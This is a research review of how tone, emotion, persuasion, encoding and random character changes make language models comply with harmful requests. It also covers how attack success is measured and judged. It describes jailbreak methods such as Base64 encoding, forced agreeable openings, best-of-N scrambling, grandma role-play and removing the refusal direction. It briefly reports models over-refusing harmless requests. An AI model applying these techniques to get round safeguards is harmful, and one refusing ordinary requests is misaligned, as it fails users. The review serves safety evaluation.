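# How Emotion, Politeness, Multiple-Choice Format and Style Change Whether Language Models Refuse Harmful Requests

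## What refusal is and how its failures are counted

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train chat assistants built on these models to help with most requests and decline harmful ones, such as requests for malware or help with fraud. A refusal is a response that declines to give the harmful help, and compliance is a response that gives at least part of it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks are strings of near-gibberish produced by an optimisation program. Others reword the request in ordinary language, for example by phrasing it fearfully, very politely, as an exam question, in the past tense or in verse. Experiments with ordinary-language jailbreaks measure how much refusal depends on a request's wording rather than its content.

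### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any document and has little tendency to decline anything. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller, chosen set of data. Some of this data teaches the model to follow instructions. To teach refusal, developers have people, or a second model working from written principles, compare possible replies, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more probable. For a harmful prompt, the preferred reply is a refusal. A model that declined everything would be useless, so developers also penalise over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A model that has had this further training is called an aligned model.

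Refusal is therefore a learned tendency. Fine-tuning shifts the model's probabilities using examples with particular wordings, and the tendency may not carry over to other wordings. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the mild example of a user who wants to know what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. The user could ask this politely, in French, or after a long account of a bad day. The same answer would satisfy every version, so the harmful request stays fixed while its surface form changes. The plain version is the seed request, and the wording, tone or format placed around it is a wrapper.

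### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why a change of surface form can defeat refusal. One is "competing objectives": an aligned model has learned to produce plausible text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. One of their attacks told the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement. The demand looks harmless, so the model's training to follow instructions favours obeying it, and a refusal is very unlikely to follow such an opening. When the researchers changed the required opening to "Hello!", OpenAI's GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another attack set rules that excluded the usual language of refusal. Reversing the rules to encourage apology produced no compliance on any prompt in the test set.

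The other explanation is "mismatched generalization", which means that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 had learned to follow instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Their safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests in that form, and both models answered encoded requests that they refused in plain English.

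In early 2023 models, attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on all 32 requests taken from the developers' own safety tests, and on more than 96% of the evaluated prompts overall. The explanations have held up better than these figures, though they remain hypotheses and both could be true. They also imply different remedies. Safety training on more varied inputs should narrow a gap in coverage, whereas Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not resolve a conflict between objectives, because the conflict comes from what training rewards. It is often unclear which explanation applies to an emotional plea or a request in verse.

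### The paired experiment

Most studies of wrappers use the same procedure. The researcher takes seed requests from a public collection such as AdvBench, HarmBench or JailbreakBench, rewrites each one, sends the rewritten versions to a target model along with the originals for comparison, and has a judge label every response as compliant or not. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. It should compare the response with the seed request, not the rewritten one, because the study is meant to measure whether the user got the harmful help originally requested.

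The usual summary is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that receive a response judged compliant. With one response to each request, a model judged to comply with 20 of 100 requests has an ASR of 20%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds across a whole population of harmful requests, by an ideal standard of success. The estimate is based on a finite set of seed requests and a judge that can make mistakes.

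*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 370 seed requests, each in five forms: the original, a paraphrase made by machine translation into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a Chinese-English mixture, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models received identical text. Some requests are much easier to refuse than others, and comparing results within each seed removes that variation. It also shows how many responses changed in each direction. With GPT-4o-mini, the Chinese translation changed 24 responses from safe to unsafe and 2 from unsafe to safe, a net rise in unsafe responses of about six percentage points.

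### Counting any success among several

Many studies count a seed request as broken if at least one of k versions or attempts succeeds. The resulting rate, called any-of-k success, can be high even when each attempt rarely succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if a request comes in 11 versions, the number of tones in the experiment described in the next section, and each has a 5% chance of success, the rate is 1 − 0.95^11, or about 43%.

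The assumption that versions of a request succeed or fail independently is doubtful. If each of 11 versions gets past refusal for 5% of requests, the share of requests for which at least one version works could be anywhere from 5%, if it is the same requests every time, to 55%, if they are different each time. Real results show a good deal of overlap. At the rates Zhou and colleagues measured for their five forms, independence would mean that at least one form worked for between 26% and 58% of requests, depending on the model. The observed range was 12% to 28%.

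Any-of-k success is a reasonable measure of whether a persistent user will eventually get through, but it is misleading when a study compares it with a single attempt at the plain request. Models normally choose each word partly at random, to a degree fixed by a setting called temperature, so a request that fails once may succeed on a later try without any change. The fair control is to send the plain request k times with the same settings and count success in the same way. Any remaining difference then comes from the rewriting rather than the extra attempts.

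This control can produce many successes by itself. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. With one reply to each request, none of their three judging methods found a success. With 100 replies to each, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, a check for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request, and a stricter model judge did so for half. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 plain requests 50 times each on the chat version of the same model, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 elaborate jailbreaks reached 88% with about as many attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is loose because the judges differed and the plain requests were run at a very high temperature of 2.0. At temperature 0, where replies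 vary little, the control may add nothing. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their plain requests five times on two models, none of the 370 changed from safe to unsafe.

### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

Even random changes to the text that carry no meaning raise the success rate further. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) altered 159 HarmBench requests by scrambling characters, capitalising letters at random and introducing small character errors. They sent variants of each request until one succeeded or they had tried 10,000. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time. The rate rose to 41% with up to 100 variants and 78% with up to 10,000. People checked the responses that the automatic judge had flagged.

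Hughes and colleagues also ran the equal-attempts control, comparing 500 plain repeats with 500 variants at temperature 1. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the variants reached 68%, 3.5 times the rate for plain repetition, which implies that repetition alone reached about 19%. Compared with a single plain request, the gain looks more than a hundredfold. On GPT-4o, the variants reached 56%, 22 times the rate for plain repetition, so repetition explains a much smaller share of the effect on that model.

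The researchers found no pattern in the successful variants, which often failed when sent again. At temperature 1, resent variants drew a harmful response 46% of the time from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% from GPT-4o. The ASR still rose predictably with the number of attempts. Its negative logarithm fell roughly as a power law, and a curve fitted to the first 1,000 text attempts predicted the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

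Claims about emotion or politeness must therefore meet a demanding standard. If a study tries a dozen tones and counts a success with any of them, some of its gain might have come from varying the prompt in any way, not from tone specifically. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a stronger baseline than plain repetition.

### What can go wrong with the count

Even when the number of attempts is equal, a measured rise in ASR can mislead. The rewrite may have changed what the request means, the judge may misread an unusual style, or the response may appear to comply but give no useful help.

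Rewritten requests lose their harmful meaning often enough that they need checking. In the five-form experiment, the judge model rated the harmful intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixtures, but in only 82% of the indirect questions, some of which had become abstract. If a model answers a rewrite that has become harmless, a judge that checks only for refusal phrases will wrongly count a successful attack, while a judge that compares the answer with the original request will count the model as safe, even though it never received the harmful request. Some seed requests are not clearly forbidden in the first place. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden political requests from one published collection and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.

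Judges make mistakes, which can distort a comparison between wrapped and plain requests if they make more mistakes on one side. For example, a request in verse may bring a reply in verse, which a judge may grade less accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge correctly counts, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates average 60% and 46% because the judge's errors split differently between missed successes and false ones. Any-of-k counting makes false successes more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, independently, then 11 attempts yield a false success 43% of the time from a model that never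 complies.

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) counted how often judges changed their verdicts when fixed sentences were added to otherwise unchanged model replies. GPT-4o-mini reversed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts when a token refusal was placed before the harmful answer, and Llama Guard 4, a model built for moderation, reversed 12.3% of its own when a claim of educational purpose was added. Most of the eight judges changed few verdicts, and additions that changed only the tone had much smaller effects. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that restyling a model's output could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) reworded the judge's instructions but kept the responses and the judge model fixed, and the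 measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most negative assessment. It compared four automatic judges with human labels on model responses to attacks and found accuracy close to chance. Another automatic judge had already flagged all 6,642 labelled responses as harmful, so the sample over-represents hard cases. The judge in the five-form experiment, however, agreed well with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Researchers need to test a judge's reliability on each kind of response it will grade.

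Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success without scoring its quality, so their count can include empty compliance. A check for refusal phrases is cruder still. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, 96% counted as successes under that check and 2.7% under a stricter judge. Many of the replies from one model had merely translated the request back into English. The stricter judge used the scoring rule of StrongREJECT, a benchmark designed to discount such empty replies. The rule rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) a response is, each from 1 to 5, and computes (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8, where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer rated 1 on both scales. Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.5, so a response rated 3 on both scales, which scores exactly 0.5, did not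 count as a success.

### The refusal direction

Besides counting responses, researchers can examine the internal workings of models whose weights are public. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the activations (the long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer) of 13 open chat models as they read harmful and harmless instructions. They averaged the activations for each group of instructions and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. They chose the most effective such direction r, scaled it to length 1, and removed it from every activation x by computing x − (x·r)r. The models then largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga. This is called the refusal direction,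 and its strength predicts and controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found clearly different directions for different types of refusal, although strengthening any of them raised refusal and over-refusal in nearly the same way. *HARC* (2026) separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and found that they diverge most in the late layers. A model may therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it, and *HARC* proposes that some successful jailbreaks work this way.

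## One set of harmful requests in eleven tones

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) put 512 harmful requests into eleven tones and sent all the versions to 16 models. They report that tone raises the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points. Some tones drew more harmful answers than others, but much of the reported rise appears to come from giving each restyled request eleven chances and each plain request only one.

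### How the test worked

Panda and Rai took their seed requests from three public collections. They drew 200 from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which contains 510 harmful tasks, 200 of them plain requests that need no accompanying text or image. Another 156 came from MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts that *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced. Most of those 315 came from Anthropic's attempts to provoke harmful output. The remaining 156 came from JailbreakHub, a set of 1,405 jailbreak prompts that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected for *Do Anything Now* from what people had shared online. The prompts in JailbreakHub average 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many tell the model to play a character or ignore its earlier instructions.

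The eleven tones were angry, curious, pleading, fearful, flattering, compassionate, passive-aggressive, polite, sad, scolding and threatening. Panda and Rai produced each tone in two ways. For the template version, they wrote one fixed text per tone and inserted the request into it word for word. For the rewritten version, they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rephrase the whole request in the given tone, preserve its meaning and keep the wording short and natural.

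The target models included four from Meta's Llama 3 family and seven from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok 4. All date from 2024 or 2025, and many are small. Panda and Rai ran them at temperature 0 and limited each response to 512 tokens. GPT-4.1 then judged each response as "Ethical" or "Unethical".

### Results by model

The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, in percent, for seven of the models. The last row averages Panda and Rai's results for all 16. The "neutralized" column gives the rates with a defence discussed below.

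| Model | Plain | Template | Rewritten | Neutralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 62.0 | 64.5 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.5 | 23.5 | 63.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35.5 | 45.5 | 74.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 11.5 | 28.0 | 11.5 |
| Grok 4 | 14.0 | 30.5 | 28.5 | 5.5 |
| Average of 16 models | 10.4 | 19.8 | 36.1 | 11.0 |

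The 57-point figure comes from Llama-3.2-3B, which complied with 7.0% of plain requests and 64.5% of rewritten ones. The average rise was about 26 points. Qwen2.5-72B rose 5.5 points, from complying with 3 of 200 requests to 14.

Panda and Rai describe the weakness as "scaling-resistant", meaning that it persists in larger models. Their Llama results support this, but their Qwen results do not. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate for rewritten requests fell from 74.0% for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to 7.0% for the largest, with 72 billion. Llama-3.3-70B did about as badly as Llama-3.2-3B, and much worse than a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which reached 25.5%. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini was as resistant as the largest Qwen. Training probably matters more than size here. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33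 models and defences and similarly found that robustness did not depend on model size.

### What counts as a success

Panda and Rai use the usual attack success rate, but they do not state in the main text or the appendices how they combine eleven responses to one request into a single result. Their numbers are strong evidence that they count a request as a success if any of the eleven attempts succeeds.

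The paper's main table appears to count a rewritten request as successful if it gets through in any of the eleven tones. Every HarmBench rate in the table is a multiple of 0.5%, which is one request in 200. Counting each of the 2,200 styled responses separately would give a much finer scale. The paper also explains the largest rises by saying that "at least one linguistic style" gets through where the original wording fails. The clearest evidence is that the rewritten requests average 36.1% on HarmBench, while the most successful single tone averages 13.8% across the models. An average over all eleven tones could not exceed the rate for the best one.

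The main table therefore seems to compare eleven attempts with one. All 96 of its comparisons between styled and plain requests show a rise, as one would expect if the extra attempts caused part of it. Because the models ran at temperature 0, eleven paraphrases without any marked tone, scored by the same rule, would be a better control than eleven repeats of the plain request.

### Which tones worked

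The results for individual tones don't have this problem, since each tone had the same number of attempts. The next table lists them as percentages, ordered by success on HarmBench. The "new" column shows the share of HarmBench cases in which the tone succeeded and the plain request had failed. The plain averages are again calculated from the main results.

| Tone | MultiJail | JailbreakHub | HarmBench | HarmBench, new |
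|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 6.9 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 9.0 |
| Fearful | 6.9 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Compassionate | 6.7 | 11.3 | 12.2 | 8.7 |
| Sad | 5.2 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Polite | 4.4 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Flattering | 5.1 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Pleading | 4.0 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Angry | 3.9 | 10.7 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Threatening | 3.2 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Scolding | 2.6 | 10.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
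| Passive-aggressive | 2.7 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Plain request | 4.9 | 32.1 | 10.4 | – |

Requests written in a curious, fearful or compassionate tone had the highest success rates on HarmBench and MultiJail, while requests in hostile tones had low success rates. On HarmBench, fearful requests succeeded almost five times as often as scolding ones. Success rates differed much less between tones on JailbreakHub.

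Most single tones gave an attacker no advantage over plain wording. Three of the eleven beat the average for plain wording on HarmBench, five did on MultiJail, some barely, and none did on JailbreakHub. Politeness, which a later section covers, fell below that average on all three datasets.

Panda and Rai do not say whether the tone results combine templates with rewrites. If the results combine equal numbers of each, the rate for the rewrites alone could be up to twice the figure shown. Even then, the angry, pleading, threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive versions would stay below the plain rate on HarmBench, and no single tone could reach 36.1%.

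The "new" column also lets us estimate how many successes a tone loses. Fearful requests succeeded in 13.2% of cases, including 9.7% that were new, which leaves only 3.5% where the plain request had also worked. Plain requests worked in 10.4% of cases overall. If both tables use the same denominator, fearful wording gained 9.7 points and lost about 6.9, while angry wording gained 1.5 and lost about 7.5. Changing the tone thus seems to turn many harmful answers into safe ones, and those losses don't show up in any-of-eleven counting.

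### Tone or grammar

Panda and Rai suggest that models have learned to associate curious, polite or vulnerable language with legitimate requests, while safety training focuses on openly harmful requests in neutral wording. This form of the mismatched-generalization explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the rewrites allow another explanation.

The instructions to GPT-4.1 included one example, a violent request rewritten in every tone. The curious, fearful, compassionate and sad versions also turned the direct question into a hypothetical one about what someone might do or what would be possible, while the angry, pleading, scolding and threatening versions kept it direct. The four tones with hypothetical wording in the example were also the four most successful on HarmBench. GPT-4.1 received this example each time it produced a set of rewrites, so it may well have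 applied the same pattern to the other requests. Pleading is as emotional as fear but kept the direct wording in the example, and it succeeded only about a third as often. Some of the apparent effect of fear may therefore come from hypothetical phrasing.

The templates partly test whether grammatical changes explain the rise, because they leave the request's wording unchanged. For Llama-3.2-3B, they worked nearly as well as the rewrites, at 62.0% against 64.5%, so grammatical changes to the request cannot account for most of that model's rise. For Llama-3.3-70B, they reached only 23.5%, against 63.0% for the rewrites. However, most of the templates press the model to answer as well as expressing a tone, and the polite one also asks for clarity and accuracy, so their effect may not come from tone alone. Panda and Rai did not include a template of similar length that pressed for an answer without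 any emotion.

A later experiment isolated stated emotion more cleanly. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added a short first-person statement of calm or distress before each request and left the request itself unchanged. It used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests held back for validation. Llama-3.1-8B gave no substantive help with any harmful request in either condition. Qwen3-8B gave substantive help with 0% of harmful requests after a calm statement and 0.52% after a distressed one, which corresponds to a single answer.

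Distress had a larger effect on harmless requests, making the models less helpful. The share of these requests that received no substantive answer rose from 18.23% to 21.35% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.73% to 22.92% on Qwen3-8B. Some of these replies offered reassurance and ignored the question. In both models, distress moved the activations for harmless requests towards refusal but barely moved those for harmful ones.

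These results do not directly contradict the rates for fearful rewrites. Miao and colleagues tried each request only once, and their statements of distress were unrelated to the request, whereas a fearful rewrite can give fear as the reason for asking. Still, the results make it unlikely that expressing a negative emotion is enough by itself to weaken refusal in models of this kind.

### How reliable the judge was

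To check GPT-4.1 as a judge, Panda and Rai had two people label 400 responses from GPT-4o mini and Cohere's Command R+. The two agreed closely (kappa 0.94). GPT-4.1 missed an unethical response in 6.0% of cases and wrongly flagged a harmless one in 1.5%. Qwen2.5-72B did better, missing 1.5% and wrongly flagging 3.0%, but Panda and Rai still chose GPT-4.1 because a Qwen judge might have favoured the Qwen models in the test.

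The 6.0% figure for missed harmful responses looks small partly because most of the 400 responses were harmless. If the percentages are shares of all 400, GPT-4.1 missed 24 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 6 harmless ones. It flagged 69 in total, according to the main table, so about 63 of its flags would be correct. There would then be about 87 harmful responses, of which GPT-4.1 missed more than a quarter. Most of its misses involved misinformation or subtle persuasion.

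The reported rates are therefore probably too low for this kind of content. It is harder to tell how the errors affect the comparison between tones, because all 400 responses used to check the judge were replies to plain requests. Replies to fearful or flattering requests may be worded differently.

The judge's criterion was also broader than whether the user got the harmful help. Its instructions defined "Unethical" as containing harmful, offensive, biased or otherwise unethical content, while Mazeika and colleagues ask whether the response carries out the requested behaviour. The difference matters for one of the failures that Panda and Rai list, where the model answered a request about spreading a virus on a subway with only general facts, such as that coughing and touching surfaces can pass on an infection.

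### Rewriting the prompt as a defence

Panda and Rai also tested a defence in which GPT-4.1 rephrased each styled prompt in a neutral tone, trying to preserve its meaning, before the target model received it. Averaged over the 16 models, the success rate fell from 36.1% to 11.0% on HarmBench, from 28.8% to 7.6% on MultiJail and from 48.7% to 5.7% on JailbreakHub. On HarmBench, this is close to the plain rate of 10.4%. Llama-3.2-3B remained at 21.0%, three times its plain rate.

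Panda and Rai treat these reductions as causal evidence that tone, rather than incidental paraphrasing, drives much of the jailbreak success. The JailbreakHub results weaken that argument. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 49.4% of the original JailbreakHub prompts but only 7.0% of the neutralized ones, and the average across all the models fell from 32.1% to 5.7%. Removing an added tone should at most return a prompt to its original success rate. A fall this far below that rate means the rewriting removed something besides an added tone.

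For JailbreakHub, it is fairly clear that the rewriting removed the long role-play scenarios and instructions to ignore the rules that the collected prompts rely on, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to return a short, natural question. Panda and Rai do not specify which part of the collection they sampled, but a drop of this size fits the long prompts well. HarmBench shows a smaller effect of the same kind, with Grok 4 complying with 14.0% of the plain requests and 5.5% of the neutralized ones.

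Rewording can also raise the success rate without a deliberate change of tone. When Shen and colleagues modified 10% of the words in the most effective online jailbreaks, success against a late-2023 version of ChatGPT rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. To separate the effect of tone from that of rewording, Panda and Rai would have needed a second set of rewrites in which GPT-4.1 reworded each styled prompt without changing its tone.

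They also do not report how many neutral versions of each request they scored. If they neutralized all eleven rewrites and counted an attack as successful when any version worked, the styled and neutral conditions had the same number of attempts. The drop from 36.1% to 11.0% on HarmBench would then be good evidence that the styled wording itself had an effect, although the eleven neutral versions would probably be very similar and give an attacker little variety. If they scored only one neutral version, part of the drop comes from having ten fewer attempts.

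Rewriting prompts as a defence predates this experiment and does not depend on tone. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) used ChatGPT to paraphrase prompts containing optimised attack strings. Success rates fell almost to the level without an attack for Vicuna and Guanaco, and below that level for Alpaca. The paraphrasing also made the models' answers worse. Paraphrasing protects less well against more elaborate disguises. In *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025), paraphrasing by GPT-4o reduced attack success from 70.76% to 48.65% on Claude 3.5 and from 72.88% to 44.42% on Llama 3.

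Panda and Rai acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the neutralizer, and they report no results for harmless requests. Neutral rewriting might help some distressed users, given how often distress led the models in the *EmoRSS* experiment to withhold a harmless answer. But it would also hide the distress from the model, which could matter when someone asks for medical or crisis advice.

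## Emotional appeals and other persuasion

Unlike an angry or fearful tone, an emotional appeal uses a feeling as a reason to help. The "grandma" prompts that people shared online in 2023 are among the best-known early examples. Users told a chatbot to play their late grandmother and presented dangerous instructions as something she used to recite. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, cite one from Reddit that obtained a bomb recipe. They class it as an emotional appeal, but it is also role-play, and its success does not show which of the two mattered.

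Later experiments found that persuasive wording often makes models more likely to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. The measured effect ranges from zero to almost 100 percentage points. Emotional appeals usually also include an excuse, a role or a longer prompt, so the effect of emotion alone is hard to measure.

### Forty persuasion techniques

Zeng and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. Three rely on emotion: positive emotional appeals, negative emotional appeals and storytelling. Others include logical argument, endorsement by an authority, compliments, time pressure, threats and lies about who is asking.

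The researchers first asked GPT-4 to rewrite harmful requests with these techniques, but it sometimes made the requests harmless. They therefore fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 120 examples, three for each technique, to paraphrase any request with a chosen technique. For each of 42 harmful requests, this paraphraser produced 20 versions per technique, 33,600 prompts in all. The researchers tested these prompts on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

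GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were the most effective persuasion techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories of harm. Emotional appeals ranked below these two, and threats were comparatively ineffective. The effect of emotional appeals depended on the topic. Negative appeals, for example, worked better on requests about political campaigning than on requests for legal advice.

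The paper's best-known result comes from a second experiment with 50 AdvBench requests, where persuasion succeeded on 92% of the requests with Llama 2 7B and GPT-4, and 94% with GPT-3.5. The researchers trained the paraphraser for this experiment on 230 prompts that had already worked. Each request got up to ten trials, and each trial went through the 40 techniques until one succeeded, so an attacker could make as many as 400 attempts per request.

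With three trials, or at most 120 prompts, persuasion got GPT-4 to comply with 88% of harmful requests. PAIR, an automated method in which one model keeps revising a jailbreak, succeeded on 54% with a similar number of prompts, so the number of attempts doesn't fully explain persuasion's success. Persuasion failed completely on two early Claude models. Zeng and colleagues thought this might be due to Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training.

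### Emotion added to an excuse

*The Emotional Baby Is Truly Deadly* (Xun, Jia and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested models that accept images as well as text, most of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The requests came from MM-SafetyBench, which pairs images with harmful requests in 13 risk categories. A system called EmoAgent gave each request a socially acceptable excuse, then rewrote the result in an exaggerated style, either sweet and pleading or rude and impatient.

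This design separates the effect of the excuse from that of the emotional style. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The first row is the average of the results for the eight open models.

| Model | Plain | Excuse | Excuse, pleading | Excuse, rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 8 open models | 35.1 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21.1 | 43.8 | 74.4 | 78.9 |
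| GPT-4o | 18.7 | 35.6 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.7 | 28.1 | 48.7 | 52.9 |
| o4-mini | 7.3 | 9.3 | 13.8 | 12.9 |

On the open models, the excuse raised the success rate by about 29 points and the emotional style raised it by another 24. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini hardly changed. The four commercial models received only ten inputs per category, or 130 in total, and their percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 130, so these results deserve some caution.

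EmoAgent's rude prompts worked as well as its pleading ones, although in Panda and Rai's experiment fearful and compassionate requests did far better than angry ones. EmoAgent's two styles may have worked equally well because both carried the same excuse, or because both were emotionally intense. On the open model Keye-VL-8B, success rose as Xun and colleagues increased the emotional intensity from low to high. They measured intensity by counting features such as interjections, stretched words, repeated punctuation, emoji and odd capitals, so the more intense prompts also looked less like normal text. The Best-of-N experiments showed that random capitals and character errors can help a jailbreak even when they express no emotion.

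The models often answered even when their written reasoning had identified a risk in the image. In such cases, Keye-VL-8B gave a harmful answer 23.1% of the time with the plain request, 76.6% with the excuse and 95.9% with the excuse in a rude style.

Success rates were highest in categories where it is least clear that a model should refuse. Pleading requests to Keye-VL-8B succeeded 99.7% of the time for health advice and 99.3% for financial advice, compared with 79.2% for physical harm. Models should answer many health questions, so a judge that treats the whole category as forbidden will count some reasonable replies as failures.

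### Emotion compared with filler

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compared emotional manipulation with other ways of altering a prompt. The researchers collected 198 jailbreak prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025, altered each one in 71 ways, and sent the altered prompts to nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Emotional manipulation succeeded in 4.9% of trials, compared with 2.7% for Base64 encoding. Its highest success rate was 11.2%, on Claude 4 Sonnet.

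Gasmi and colleagues conclude that psychological attacks clearly outperform technical ones. However, the 4.9% success rate is only for the best psychological technique, emotional appeals, and padding a prompt with harmless text succeeded in 4.4% of trials. The design called for 1,782 trials of each alteration, so the gap between the two is about nine successes and could easily be chance. The starting prompts were also already jailbreaks, so these rates do not show what emotion adds to a plain request.

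A later paper, *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026), tested contradictory but harmless instructions rather than refusal. For example, models were told to argue that remote work improves productivity and also that it reduces it. Just before the second instruction, the researchers placed a short prefix that expressed distress, claimed authority, mentioned a past favour or used some other kind of influence. As a deliberate control, they also tested a prefix of meaningless text of similar length.

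On average, five open models followed only the second instruction in 3.8% of responses with no prefix, 26.3% with filler and 44.6% with an emotional prefix. Filler alone produced more than half of that rise. It also increased the share of responses that followed only the first instruction, from 9.0% to 30.3%, so part of its effect was to stop the models from attempting both. Emotional prefixes added 18 points beyond filler. Prefixes that gave orders or claimed authority raised the share that followed only the second instruction to 55.1%.

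Geng and colleagues chose harmless instructions because refusal training varies unpredictably between models and versions. They note that the prompts from the taxonomy of 40 techniques had stopped working on updated models. Their experiment cannot show that filler weakens refusal, although the PrompTrend result for padding suggests it does. Studies that add an emotional story to a harmful request should also test a neutral passage of the same length, but most have not.

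### Seven principles of influence

The social psychologist Robert Cialdini is known for seven principles of influence: authority, commitment (people try to stay consistent with what they have already done), liking, reciprocity (people return favours), scarcity, social proof (people do what others do) and unity (people favour members of their own group). Several work through feelings such as gratitude, loyalty or urgency, though none is itself an emotion.

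*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) used a model without safety training to rewrite 520 AdvBench requests according to each principle. Success rates rose on all six open models it tested. On Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, the rate rose from 0.8% to 29.4%, and on Vicuna it rose from 19.4% to 71.7%. The paper reports gains of 56% to 97% because it divides each rise by the new rate. In percentage points, the gains were 26 to 52.

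A request counted as a success if any of its seven rewrites worked, but each plain request was tried only once. Even if the rewrites worked no better than plain wording, seven attempts could raise the success rate up to sevenfold. That would bring Phi-4, Llama 2 and Gemma 3 to at most 5%, 11% and 15%. Their measured rates were 28% to 30%, so some rewrites must have worked better than plain wording. Vicuna, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 already complied with about a fifth of the plain requests, so the extra attempts alone could explain their whole increase.

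The ranking of the principles differed between models, hence the "fingerprint" in the title. Authority had the most influence on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 and the least on Llama 3.

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), including Cialdini, avoided the problem of unequal attempts. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone that left out or neutralised the persuasion principle. For instance, the authority prompt said that a famous AI developer had promised the model's help, while its control attributed the promise to an unknown person. They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and condition, 28,000 in total.

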